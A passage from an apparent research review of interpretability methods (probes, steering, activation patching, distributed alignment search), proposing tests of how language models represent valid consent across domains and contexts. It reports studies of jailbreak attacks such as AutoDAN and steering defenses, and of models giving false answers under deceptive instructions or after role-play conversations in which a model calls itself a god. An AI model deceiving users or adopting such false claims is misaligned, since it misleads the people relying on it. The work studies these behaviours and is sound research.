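The words that triggered the probes most strongly support the same conclusion. The study's top-ten lists for weapons and data theft, taken from different layers, share nine words, including "the", "Halifax", "spokesman" and "Fairfield", none of which is harmful. On new collections of harmful and harmless prompts, all 55 probes combined had an average accuracy of only 0.65. Because that test combined the probes, it doesn't show whether a probe for weapons would recognize racial hate.

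Shah and colleagues also removed each probe's direction from the vectors and trained a new probe on what was left. Average accuracy fell only from 0.90 to about 0.87. The new directions were again close to a single line, although less so than the original ones, with one line accounting for 84% of their squared length in every layer. The model therefore had at least one more direction that separated the two groups of requests, even though a single line dominated the original probes.

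Removing directions while the model answered 100 harmful prompts had little effect, whether the researchers removed all 55 or only the dominant one. In both cases, the share of safe answers rose from 89% to 91%, a difference of two prompts that could easily be chance.

Steering had a much larger effect. When the researchers pushed Llama's vectors away from the dominant direction while keeping their length constant, harmful answers to the same prompts almost disappeared, and accuracy on MMLU fell slightly. Against AutoDAN, a program that rewrites prompts until the model complies, steering cut the success rate from 94% to 50%. In Qwen2-7B-Instruct, AutoDAN succeeded every time with or without steering. The Llama results show that steering along this direction can change the model's behavior, but a direction that separates everyday requests from all other text, without isolating harm, might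 have the same effect. A random push of the same size would have been a useful comparison.

A study of consent could make the same mistake by comparing invalid cases from each domain with one pool of neutral sentences. The four probes would then look alike because they were all trained against the same neutral sentences. Each domain needs its own valid cases, as in the crossed design, so that the medical probe, for example, has to distinguish a patient who consented freely from one who didn't.

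## Checking whether a direction keeps its meaning as the context changes

A validity probe can work in all four domains and still fail later in a conversation about one of them. Researchers usually train probes on short prompts with nothing before them. If a clinic manager has told a model at length that silence counts as consent, the direction that separated valid from invalid consent in the short prompts may no longer separate them, or may reverse their order.

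In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (January 2026), Lampinen, Li and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported reversals of this kind for factual questions and, in one simpler test, for ethical ones. They mainly used Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. None of their questions was about consent.

### The margin score

The researchers collected yes/no questions, half of which had "yes" as the right answer. Generic questions, such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", should have the same answer in any conversation. Other questions were about the topic of one particular conversation, such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences).

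The model processed each question twice, once followed by "Yes" and once by "No", and the researchers saved the answer's vector each time. They trained a linear probe on the generic questions to tell right answers from wrong ones. Because the probe scores both answers, the result doesn't depend on which one the model would have chosen.

For a question $q_i$ with right answer $a_i^+$ and wrong answer $a_i^-$, let $\phi(q, a)$ be the probe's score before conversion to a probability. The *margin* of a set of questions is

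$$\text{margin} = \sum_i \big[\phi(q_i, a_i^+) - \phi(q_i, a_i^-)\big]$$

Here is an example with invented scores:

| Question | Context | Right answer | Wrong answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound in a vacuum | Empty prompt | 3.0 | −3.0 | 6.0 |
| | After a conversation about consciousness | 2.5 | −2.5 | 5.0 |
| Qualia | Empty prompt | 2.0 | −2.0 | 4.0 |
| | After a conversation about consciousness | −1.0 | 2.0 | −3.0 |

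The margin for qualia falls from 4 to −3, so the wrong answer now scores higher. If the conversation had raised all the scores by 2, both margins would have stayed the same, so a shifted threshold alone can't explain a negative margin. However, the margin is a sum, so a few large reversals can make it negative even if the answers to most questions are still in the right order.

### Opposite day

The simplest test was a short prompt in which the user says that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. The model's scripted reply follows this rule by denying that it is opposite day. Two examples follow, in which the model answers that all the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is larger than the sun.

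The margin for new science questions shrank after the announcement and became negative after the examples. A direction that separated ethical from unethical answers also reversed. Both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B, but less clearly, perhaps because that model answered only 73% to 78% of the ethics questions correctly even without the prompt.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the original direction tracked the answer the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. They therefore retrained the factuality probe on generic questions with and without the opposite-day prompt, so that the new direction had to score true answers higher in both situations. They used this direction for their main experiments, but did not do the same retraining for ethics.

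### Conversations about consciousness and chakras

The researchers then inserted two existing conversations into Gemma's context as if Gemma had taken part in them. One was a published discussion about whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god.

In both cases, the margin for questions about the topic became negative, while the margin for generic questions stayed roughly the same. The retrained direction had withstood opposite day but not these conversations. The reversal appeared at around layers 24 to 26, where the probe first became reliable, and continued through the later layers. The model's own answers changed too. The table shows the percentage it got right:

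| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | Consciousness conversation | Chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The study treats denying that the model has qualia as the factual answer, but this is less settled than whether sound travels through a vacuum. The chakras result avoids most of this problem. The study also classed questions about the model's identity as generic, but accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after the conversation in which the model calls itself a god, so the line between generic and relevant questions isn't always clear.

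Several variations help to explain the reversals:

- When the researchers had the conversation about consciousness with Gemma itself, its representations changed in a similar way.
- In a scripted argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, the margin swung back and forth with the speaker.
- After the chakras conversation, the user announced that it had been an evaluation and the model criticized its own replies. The margin for chakras moved back toward the correct answers but stayed below zero.
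- A science-fiction story about a civilization inside the sun changed the margin very little. A story about a conscious language model with Gemma's name changed it somewhat more, but still much less than the conversations did.

The 12-billion-parameter Gemma model showed similar but weaker reversals, and the 4-billion-parameter model showed little change. A small model whose consent direction seems stable may just be too weak to adapt to the conversation.

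The effect of steering could also reverse. The researchers steered with a different direction, which predicts whether the answer will be "yes" and comes from the token before the answer. Adding it made "yes" more likely in an empty prompt and after the consciousness conversation, but made "no" more likely after the chakras conversation. Because this direction comes from a different token, the experiment doesn't show that the direction used for the margins controls the model's answers.

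### How a sign flip defeats a linear probe

Suppose $v$ is 1 for valid consent and −1 for invalid consent, and $s$ is 1 in ordinary contexts and −1 in contexts that reverse the signal. Let the model's vector be

$$h = m_s + s\,v\,u$$

where $m_s$ marks the context and $u$ is the direction of the signal. A probe $w$ gives the score $w \cdot m_s + s\,v\,(w \cdot u)$. The difference between a valid and an invalid case in the same context is

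$$2s\,(w \cdot u)$$

Valid cases score higher than invalid ones if $w \cdot u$ is positive in ordinary contexts, but only if it is negative in reversing contexts. So $u$ is a perfect probe in ordinary contexts and $-u$ is one in reversing contexts, but no single $w$ works in both. Setting a separate threshold for each context doesn't help, because $m_s$ cancels out of the difference between valid and invalid scores.

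A researcher who pools the contexts can easily miss this failure. With equal numbers of all four combinations and a clear context marker, a linear probe can still classify three of the four correctly. Its accuracy is then 75%, although it may be perfect in ordinary contexts and no better than chance in the others. The context-indexed function $w(s) = s\,u$ solves the problem. It is the earlier rule $w(c) = w_0 + Mc$ with the common core $w_0$ equal to zero.

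Most real reversals are probably less complete. For negation, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, fitted the general and reversing truth directions described earlier with the equation

$$h = \mu + v\,g + s\,v\,p$$

where $v$ now stands for true or false, $s$ for affirmative or negated, $\mu$ for the topic's average vector, $g$ for the general direction and $p$ for the reversing one. On topics left out of the fitting, $g$ had an AUROC close to 1 for affirmative and negated statements alike. The AUROC of $p$ was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones.

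*The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) separates the stable part of a direction from the part that reverses by calculating one truth direction from affirmative statements and another from negated ones. Their sum points along the stable part, and their difference points along the reversing part. For example, suppose the stable part is $g = (1, 0)$ and the reversing part is $p = (0, 2)$. The direction is then $(1, 2)$ in ordinary contexts and $(1, -2)$ in reversing ones, and the cosine similarity between the two is −0.6. A probe along $(1, 2)$ ranks everything backwards in the reversing context, but a probe along $(1, 0)$ works in both.

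This explains how retraining on opposite-day prompts could succeed, and why it might not be enough. Training on empty prompts alone can't separate $g$ from $p$, because the context never changes. Adding opposite-day prompts removes whatever reverses on opposite day, but it doesn't remove anything that reverses only in other contexts, such as a conversation about chakras.

The new direction might also be a by-product of how models combine information. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, discusses evidence that a linear probe can often detect whether exactly one of two unrelated features is present. If so, retraining could find a direction for "the expected answer, reversed if it is opposite day", which would match the truth in both training contexts without representing truth. The evidence is mixed, because one commenter who tried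 to reproduce the finding in another model got over 90% accuracy for the separate features but at most 75% for the combination, a level that a much simpler rule can also reach.

### Is it the expected answer, a role or the context?

One explanation for the reversals is that the direction always represented "the answer expected here" rather than "factual" or "ethical". The opposite-day results favor this explanation. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, seem to provide further support. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge statements under honest, neutral and deceptive instructions. Llama's accuracy on simple affirmative statements fell from 97% under the honest instruction to 10% under the deceptive one. Linear probes could predict the model's instructed answer under all three instructions.

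Long and colleagues conclude that the model preserves the factual signal and reverses its answer in later layers. But they describe training a separate probe for each instruction, so a signal that changes sign halfway through the network would give the same result. Applying the probe trained on the honest prompts to the deceptive ones, without retraining, would distinguish these two explanations.

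The results from the conversations are harder to explain by expected answers alone. After retraining, the factuality direction no longer followed the expected answer on opposite day, but it still reversed in the chakras conversation. On opposite day, the model gives false answers as part of an explicit game, while in the chakras conversation it presents its claims as true.

Lampinen and colleagues favor an explanation based on *role play*, in which the model's representations fit the character it is portraying. The argument between two copies is the best evidence, because the topic stays the same and only the role changes. The partial recovery after the model criticizes itself also fits this explanation. The weak effect of the stories is less convincing, because the stories also differ from the conversations in content. For example, a story about the sun doesn't include claims that the model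 is conscious or that chakras have powers.

A more cautious reading is that the representation depends on context, whether or not the model is playing a role. This fits all the results, but it predicts little until someone specifies which contexts matter. Some of the dependence may also be noise. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) placed different sentences before a claim and measured how much the outputs of truth probes changed. For one Llama 2 7B probe trained on claims without preceding sentences, random characters changed the output about as much as a relevant sentence did, and unrelated sentences changed it 90% as much. When training included relevant sentences, random characters had 52% of the effect of a relevant sentence, and unrelated sentences had 58%.

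The margin for general facts stayed stable, which shows that the two conversations didn't disturb everything. A stricter control would be to ask the chakra questions after the consciousness conversation. If the margin for those questions also fell, the cause would be something more general than the claims about chakras.

The evidence for ethics is much weaker. The reversal appears only in the opposite-day test, which involves no retraining or longer conversation, so the simplest explanation is still that the direction represents the answer expected in that context. The more interesting results are all about facts, whereas consent is closer to ethics than to science.

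### Values with and without an instruction

Models can also express a value because a prompt tells them to. *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* (Han, Lim and colleagues, 2026) compares this with expressing values unprompted. It uses ten values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, including benevolence, security and power, but not consent.

In the study, models answered 26,334 real user queries, once without a system prompt (a standing instruction at the start of a conversation) and once with a system prompt to prioritize a particular value. GPT-4o-mini sorted the answers by whether they expressed the value. The difference between the two groups' average vectors gave a direction for each condition. The *intrinsic* direction comes from the answers given without the system prompt, and the *prompted* direction comes from those given with it.

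The intrinsic and prompted directions for the same value partly overlapped. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, adding the intrinsic direction raised scores for that value on a six-point questionnaire by an average of 1.74, and adding the prompted one raised them by 2.21. After the researchers removed from each direction the part it shared with the other, the intrinsic direction raised scores by only 0.47, compared with 1.62 for the prompted one. This suggests that the prompted direction contains much more that the other lacks. But in free-form answers, which GPT-4o scored from 0 to 10, the remaining parts had nearly equal effects (0.48 and 0.52).

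Han and colleagues also subtracted the intrinsic direction from the prompted one for each value. The ten differences had an average cosine similarity of 0.476, so the instruction changed the directions in a partly similar way across values. Pushing a model along the average difference made it more compliant with instructions in general, including harmful ones and some that had nothing to do with values. This makes sense because the prompted direction reflects the difference between compliance and non-compliance as well as the difference between the presence and absence of the value. When the system prompt asks for security, an answer that expresses security follows the instruction, and one that doesn't ignores it.

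Even so, the result gives a simple form for a context-indexed function:

$$w_{\text{prompted}} = w_{\text{intrinsic}} + \delta$$

A researcher could measure $\delta$ on nine values and use the average to help predict the prompted direction for a tenth. With a typical cosine of 0.476 between the differences, and assuming that all ten are equally long and equally similar, that average would account for about 42% of the squared length of the tenth difference. This would be a useful correction, but most of the change would still be specific to the value.

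### Are the effects of context regular?

Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, measured how context moves the representations of about 1,000 words. Their neutral context was "Thinking of the following concept:", followed by the word. Five other contexts drew attention to something specific, such as the word's category, a typical situation or the feelings it evokes. For each word $x$ and context $c$, they calculated the displacement

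$$\phi(x, c) = h(x, c) - h(x, c_0)$$

where $c_0$ is the neutral context. The July 2026 paper treats concepts as stable in their relations to one another, while context moves each of them in its own way. It emphasizes that no single displacement fits all words. However, the paper's measure of spread implies that a word's displacement typically differed from the average direction by about 38 to 50 degrees. Random directions would differ by about 90 degrees, so the displacements had a good deal in common. Some of this may simply come from the wording of each context, which is the same for every word.

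The differences between words were partly predictable. Displacements of concrete words stayed closer to the average direction, and words with many close neighbors in meaning moved less. The correlations were modest, at most about 0.4 in absolute value. "Consent" is an abstract word, so its displacement may be harder to predict than the displacement of "hammer".

The pattern also carried over between models. Hu and colleagues predicted how a word would move in Llama, Gemma and Ministral models by finding words that moved similarly in Qwen2.5-7B. The predictions were clearly better than chance, but each one required first measuring the same word in the same context in Qwen, so the method could not predict how "consent" moves in a context that nobody has tested. Hu and colleagues also studied words, not judgments about validity, and did not test reversals.

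If the effects of context are regular, a context-indexed function needs far fewer data. Suppose a new context changes vectors by a matrix $T$, so that $h' = Th$. If $T$ is invertible, the old probe $w$ can be replaced by

$$w' = (T^{-1})^\top w$$

which gives the same scores in the new context as $w$ did in the old one. A researcher could estimate $T$ from sentences on other topics and then calculate the consent direction without labeling any consent cases in the new context. For vectors with 4,096 numbers, an unrestricted $T$ has almost 17 million entries, so the method is practical only if $T$ has a simple form:

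| Change in the new context | Effect on the old probe | What the researcher needs to adjust |
|---|---|---|
| All vectors shift by the same amount | Ranking stays the same | Threshold |
| The validity signal becomes weaker | Ranking stays the same, but the margin shrinks | Possibly the threshold |
| The validity signal changes sign | Ranking reverses | Sign |
| The validity signal moves to a perpendicular direction | Ranking falls to chance | Direction |

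Opposite day might be a simple case. It reversed both factuality and ethics, so a researcher could estimate the reversal from factual questions and test whether that estimate also predicts the reversal for ethics.

In the chakras conversation, the factuality direction reversed for chakras but not for generic facts, such as whether sound travels in a vacuum. If the model used one factuality direction for all topics, a single matrix for the whole conversation would have reversed it for both. The function would therefore have to take into account both the conversation and whether the question concerns something the conversation has redefined.

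### A dialogue that redefines consent

A test for consent could use an invented clinic with its own rules for sharing medical records. The user states two of them at the start:

- A patient who doesn't reply to a written notice within a week has consented.
- A signature counts as consent only if a witness was present.

Under the GDPR, silence is not consent, but a signature without a witness can be. The rules reverse both results, so silence counts as consent and an unwitnessed signature does not. Testing both cases helps avoid mistaking a general tendency toward "yes" for a new definition of consent.

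Unlike the claims in the chakras conversation, which don't change the facts, a clinic's stated policy changes the right answer to "Is this consent valid under the clinic's rules?". If a validity direction gives a different result when the policy is stated, it may still have kept its meaning. The questions should therefore name the standard, which is the clinic's rules in one set and the GDPR in the other.

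Two more dialogues would help to separate the explanations. One uses opposite day. In the other, the model plays a clinic manager who sincerely but wrongly insists that the GDPR accepts silence and requires a witness. In the table, "+" means that the answer that is correct under the GDPR scores higher, and "−" means that it scores lower:

| What the direction tracks | Policy dialogue, clinic's rules | Policy dialogue, GDPR | Opposite day, GDPR | Manager role-play, GDPR |
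|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity under the named standard | − | + | + | + |
| The answer expected here | − | + | − | − |
| What the character presents as true | − | + | + | − |

The retrained factuality direction matched the pattern in the last row, but it kept its meaning on opposite day only because the researchers had trained it to. Researchers need to retrain a consent direction in the same way before they can compare its results with those for factuality.

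The controls should include a patient who signs in front of a witness because the manager has threatened her, since the clinic's rules don't cover threats. Results should also stay the same for cases about surgery, sex and phone contracts, and for questions about sound and planets. To measure the effect of irrelevant text, the researcher can replace the rules with an equally long discussion of the clinic's parking.

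The closest control would change only the rule in the dialogue, so that silence does *not* count as consent and a signature needs no witness. This version has nearly the same words but agrees with the GDPR on these points, so the margins should barely move. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) makes similarly small changes to moral dilemmas, for example replacing "hostages" with "your family" while keeping the possible actions and the moral rule the same.

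The test needs about a dozen invented organizations with different rules, some for retraining the direction and the rest for testing it. As with the earlier test sentences, the researcher should check the model's own answers first. Qwen3 14B answered only 52% of the consciousness questions correctly with an empty prompt, so Lampinen and colleagues could not use it for the longer conversations.

If the margin for surgery also falls after the dialogue about records, the model's answers can help to explain why. If the model now accepts a patient's silence as consent to an operation, it has probably applied the clinic's rule too broadly. If it still answers correctly, the direction no longer tracks its judgments about surgery.

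## Intervening to see which representation the model uses

Shah and colleagues' harm probes were accurate, but removing the directions they found barely changed Llama's answers to harmful prompts. A probe can find information that the model doesn't use. For example, a model might store the validity of consent in the first number of a vector, while every later layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe could read that number perfectly, but changing it wouldn't change the model's answers. To find out what a model uses when it judges a lease, a researcher has to change part of its representation and see whether the verdict changes.

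### Moving validity from a surgery case into a lease

The test needs a valid medical case and an invalid contract case from the crossed design:

- *Source:* The surgeon explained the risks, asked to operate and said he would wait, and she gave her consent.
- *Base:* The landlord explained the costs, proposed a lease and said he would shoot, and she gave her consent.

The procedure is:

1. Ask "Was her consent valid?" after each sentence, and check that the model says "yes" for the surgery and "no" for the lease.
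2. Save both vectors at the period that ends the sentence, at one layer.
3. In the lease vector, replace only the part that seems to carry validity with the same part of the surgery vector.
4. Let the model continue with the question, and see whether its answer changes to "yes".
5. Keep the patch and ask other questions. "What did she agree to?" should still get the answer "a lease", while the answer to "Does she owe the landlord rent?" should change from "no" to "yes".

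The rent question is the strictest test. Nobody owes rent after an operation, so the model can only answer that rent is owed by treating the case as a valid contract.

If the part is a single direction $w$ of length 1, the patched vector is

$$h'_{\text{lease}} = h_{\text{lease}} + (w \cdot h_{\text{surgery}} - w \cdot h_{\text{lease}})\,w$$

This simple swap can fail even if both domains use the same direction. Suppose valid surgery cases lie at 4 along $w$ and invalid ones at 2, while valid leases lie at 7 and invalid ones at 5. Copying the value from a valid surgery case into an invalid lease moves the lease from 5 to 4, further from the valid leases. Adding the difference between valid and invalid surgery cases, which is 2, is safer and moves the lease from 5 to 7.

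The researcher should also patch in the opposite direction, from an invalid surgery case into a valid lease, because a patch that merely disrupts the model might always produce "yes". Another useful control is to make a change of the same size in a random direction.

The hypotheses predict different results. In this table of invented numbers, the middle columns show the percentage of invalid leases that the model calls valid after each change:

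| Change to the lease vector | One variable | Family | Function of context | Still "a lease" (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 | 3 | 99 |
| Random direction | 4 | 4 | 4 | 98 |
| Direction learned from contracts | 90 | 90 | 90 | 98 |
| Direction learned from surgery | 88 | 4 | 35 | 97 |
| Direction computed for contracts from a rule | 88 | No rule | 84 | 97 |
| Whole vector from the surgery case | 92 | 92 | 92 | 10 |

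The researcher has to fit the rule without using any contracts. Replacing the whole vector would be uninformative here, as the last row shows. Scott and colleagues swapped whole vectors to test whether a word's representation determines the next prediction, but here the swap would transfer information about the operation as well as the validity of the consent. The model would then treat the case as surgery and answer "yes" under all three hypotheses.

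*Separating Tongue from Thought* (2024) uses a similar design for translation. It patches between prompts that differ in language and in the concept to translate, then measures the probability of each concept in each language. These probabilities show whether a patch changed the concept, the language or both. To study consent, the prompts would differ in validity instead of concept, and in domain instead of language.

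### Choosing the part to replace

The easiest direction to intervene on is the one found by a probe trained on surgery cases. However, the probe is trained only to separate valid from invalid cases, so later layers may not use that direction.

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher can instead replace the strengths of a chosen set of features $S$:

$$h'_{\text{lease}} = h_{\text{lease}} + \sum_{i \in S} \big[f_i(h_{\text{surgery}}) - f_i(h_{\text{lease}})\big]\,d_i$$

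This leaves everything else in the lease vector unchanged, including whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. But if the dictionary has one combined feature for valid medical consent, copying that feature also copies some information about the medical domain.

*Distributed alignment search* (DAS) looks for a part of the model's representation that has the right effect when swapped between cases. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method. The researcher first writes down an algorithm that the model might be following. For consent, the algorithm could store whether the consent is valid in a variable $V$ and base its answer on $V$. The algorithm determines the right answer after every swap. If $V$ comes from a surgery case in which the consent is valid, the answer about the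 lease should be "yes".

DAS then learns a rotation matrix $R$, which describes the same vector with a new set of coordinates. The first $k$ coordinates stand for $V$. The method rotates both vectors, copies those $k$ coordinates from the source to the base, and rotates the result back:

$$h' = R^\top \begin{bmatrix} (R\,h_{\text{source}})_{1 \dots k} \\ (R\,h_{\text{base}})_{k+1 \dots d} \end{bmatrix}$$

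Some versions reserve another block of coordinates for activity that has no effect on behavior, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) explains. Training changes only $R$ and leaves the language model as it is. It minimizes

$$\mathcal{L}(R) = -\sum_{(\text{base},\,\text{source})} \log P\big(y \mid \text{base},\, h'\big)$$

where $y$ is the algorithm's answer after the swap. The usual score is *interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA), the share of swaps after which the model and the algorithm give the same answer.

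A small network from the same paper shows why the rotation is necessary. The network should output "true" only if both of its inputs are 1. Its hidden layer rotates the inputs by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" if the two resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) become (−0.34, 0.94), and (1, 1) becomes (0.60, 1.28). Copying the first input from (1, 1) into (0, 1) should change the output to "true". But copying the first hidden number gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is too low. If the researcher first rotates the hidden vectors back by 20 degrees, the first coordinate is exactly the first input, and copying it produces "true".

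Geiger and colleagues also trained a network to decide whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match within both pairs or within neither. Using DAS, they found variables for "the first pair matches" and "the second pair matches" with an IIA of 1.00, while a search through groups of neurons reached only 0.60. Both scores are the best of several runs, measured on the training data.

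### Four algorithms for checking a price

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) applied DAS to Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model. Their version also learns how many coordinates to use for each variable. They gave Alpaca a price range and an amount, and asked it to say "yes" only if the amount was within the range. Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

The researchers compared four algorithms that all solve the task perfectly, so Alpaca's ordinary answers couldn't tell them apart:

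| What the algorithm stores | Best IIA | IIA with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the amount is above the lower limit | 0.85 or more | About 0.50 |
| Whether it is above the lower limit, and whether it is below the upper one | 0.85 or more | About 0.50 |
| The midpoint of the range | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |
| The range itself | About 0.72 | About 0.60 |

The gap is larger when the scores are compared with a random rotation. The limit checks score 0.35 above a random rotation, while the other two algorithms score only 0.12 above it. The results don't distinguish between the first two algorithms.

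A study of consent needs rival algorithms too, such as one that stores whether the consent is valid and one that stores only whether there was a threat. It would also need more than the 400 sentences of the crossed design, because Alpaca's rotation matrix has 16.8 million entries. Pairing 50 surgery cases with 50 leases gives 2,500 pairs but only 100 different sentences.

Even a perfect IIA doesn't establish what a subspace represents. Geiger and colleagues trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another that differs by a single word, such as "taxi" instead of "car". Using DAS, they found a subspace for "the first word implies the second" with an IIA of 1.00. But a second rotation split this subspace into one part for each word, with an IIA of up to 0.98, so the subspace encoded the two words themselves rather than the relation between them. Splitting the subspace the same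 way failed in the network that compares pairs, with IIAs of about 0.50, so that network does seem to represent whether a pair matches.

A subspace for valid consent could likewise record only whether there was a threat. To test this, the researcher can use a delirious patient whom nobody has threatened as the source and a threatened tenant as the base. Both consents are invalid, so copying validity should leave the answer at "no", while copying only the absence of a threat would change it to "yes". A subspace that records threats and delirium separately would also leave the answer at "no", so the researcher should also try to split the subspace, as Geiger and colleagues did.

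### Patches that use an unusual pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that a patch can change the output in the expected way without finding what the model normally uses. Their simplest example is a network that turns an input $x$ into the hidden vector $(x, 0, x)$ and then calculates

$$\text{output} = 0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3 = x$$

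The first number contains $x$ but doesn't affect the output, and the second could affect it but is 0 for every input. Only the third passes $x$ on to the output. Now suppose a researcher patches along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, from an input of 5 into an input of 1. The hidden vector $(1, 0, 1)$ becomes $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5. The patch seems to have transferred the input, but it left the third number unchanged. The output changed because the patch turned a difference in the first number into a change in the second.

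Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 Small. The model completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". They used DAS to search for a direction that represents which name comes first. They searched once in one layer's *MLP*, a component that processes each token separately, and once in the main representation that passes from layer to layer.

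| What the researchers patched | Reduction in the score gap between the names | Predictions that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP vector | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Same direction without the part the next step ignores | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Learned direction in the main representation | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Same direction without the part the next step ignores | 127.5% | 63.1% |

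A reduction above 100% means that on average the wrong name now scores higher. The MLP direction looks suspicious because it has a much larger effect than the whole vector that contains it, and because most of that effect disappears when the part that should make no difference is removed. The direction in the main representation keeps nearly all of its effect when the corresponding part is removed.

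Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who developed DAS, disputed this interpretation in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They applied the same check to the third number in the toy network, which everyone agrees is the one the network uses. Some of that direction lies in the part that the output ignores. When that part is removed, a patch from 5 into 1 gives only 1.8, so the check rejects a correct answer. They also argued that DAS found nothing in the MLP, because the patch flipped only 4% of predictions in a model that gets over 90% of the sentences right. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one prediction, so a component that closes half of the gap can matter even if it rarely flips the answer alone.

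The reply shows that failing the check doesn't prove a direction is wrong. It also describes these unusual pathways as real facts about the network, which is reasonable if the aim is to learn what could change an answer. But the aim in studying consent is to learn what the model does with ordinary sentences, and a pathway that only a patch can activate doesn't show that. Patching the main representation is safer, since Makelov and colleagues consider it less prone to the problem.

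The same effect could make a family look like one variable. Suppose the vector's first number is 1 for valid surgery and −1 for invalid surgery, the second does the same for leases, and each is 0 in the other domain, so the two domains share no variable. If the researcher trains DAS on swaps from surgery to leases, DAS can still learn a mixed direction such as (0.38, 0.92). Patching along that direction from valid surgery (1, 0) into an invalid lease (0, −1) gives about (0.50, 0.21). The second number is now positive, so the model classifies the lease as valid. The researcher can avoid this by training DAS on surgery cases alone and using the leases only for testing. In this example, DAS would then learn the direction (1, 0), which has no effect on leases.

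The reply also criticizes a second experiment by Makelov and colleagues because it learned a direction from a single pair of facts, and such a direction may only make the model repeat the source's answer. This could happen with consent if the researcher patches at the end of the question, where the vector may already contain "yes". One solution is to patch from a question asking whether the surgery patient's consent was valid into one asking whether the tenant's was *invalid*. If the patch transfers validity, the answer about the tenant should be "no", whereas a copied answer would be "yes".

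### Copies elsewhere and searches that fit anything

A patch can also fail when the direction is correct. Makelov and colleagues mention that the model may represent the same feature in several places, or that normally inactive components may take over after the change. Suppose a model adds up two copies of the verdict, each −1 for an invalid lease. Changing one copy to 1 gives a total of 0, so the answer becomes less certain but doesn't flip. In the lease sentence, the model can also still use the vector at "shoot" when it processes the question, even after a patch at the period. Researchers should therefore record how far the probabilities of "yes" and "no" move, and try patching several layers or tokens at once.

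The search can be too narrow. When Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment with names, a direction in GPT-2's main representation reached an IIA of about 70%. They then searched each *attention head*, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention component. Each head scored 0% on its own, and the two most important heads scored below 20% together, because the information was spread across the heads.

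A search can also be too flexible. DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, but the theory behind it also allows non-linear maps. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, with unrestricted maps and fairly mild assumptions, any network that solves a task matches any algorithm for that task. In practice, their non-linear maps reached an IIA of 100% on the task with names even in untrained language models with random weights.

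Such a map would make the hypotheses about consent impossible to tell apart. It could detect that a case concerns a lease, select the contract direction $w_{\text{contracts}}$, and output $w_{\text{contracts}} \cdot h$ as the value of a single variable. A family of directions would then look like one variable, because the map itself would choose the direction. Researchers can therefore test the "one variable" claim only if they limit the map, for example to a rotation with $k = 1$.

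A linear search can also give misleading scores. Geiger and colleagues found that DAS could raise the IIA of a random network once its hidden layer was far larger than its input. Running the same search on an untrained copy of the language model shows how much of a score comes from the search alone. Testing on new sentences is just as important, since Sutter and colleagues describe the perfect match in their proof as a form of extreme overfitting.

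### Does steering carry over to new prompts and domains?

Patching replaces part of a vector with the corresponding part from another case. Steering adds the same direction to the vector in every case, so it is easier to try on many prompts. Evidence is mixed on whether steering's effects carry over from one prompt to another. The results below concern harm, values and truth rather than consent.

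Shah and colleagues took each model's main direction for harm from one set of questions and tested it on another. Steering with this direction nearly eliminated harmful answers in Llama and greatly reduced them in Qwen2-7B-Instruct.

Han and colleagues' value directions, which came from answers to user queries, also changed scores on a questionnaire. But the size of an effect on the questionnaire poorly predicted its size in free-form answers.

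A direction that transfers well as a probe may still steer the model badly, as Ying and colleagues' general direction for truth did in a smaller Llama model. Lampinen and colleagues found that steering along the same direction can have very different effects at different points in a conversation.

Most of these experiments apply a direction to the concept it came from, which is easier than using a direction from surgery to change verdicts on leases. If that fails, the domains may use different directions, but there are other explanations. The push may be too weak for contracts, where valid and invalid cases may lie further apart. The model may form its verdict on leases in a later layer, or it may not know the rule at all. The contract direction provides the necessary comparison, at the same layer and over the same range of strengths:

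| Contract direction changes lease verdicts | Surgery direction changes lease verdicts | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Fits a shared variable, if the model isn't just saying "yes" more often |
| Yes | No | Evidence against a shared variable at this layer |
| No | No | Says nothing about sharing |
| No | Yes | The contract direction is probably a poor estimate |

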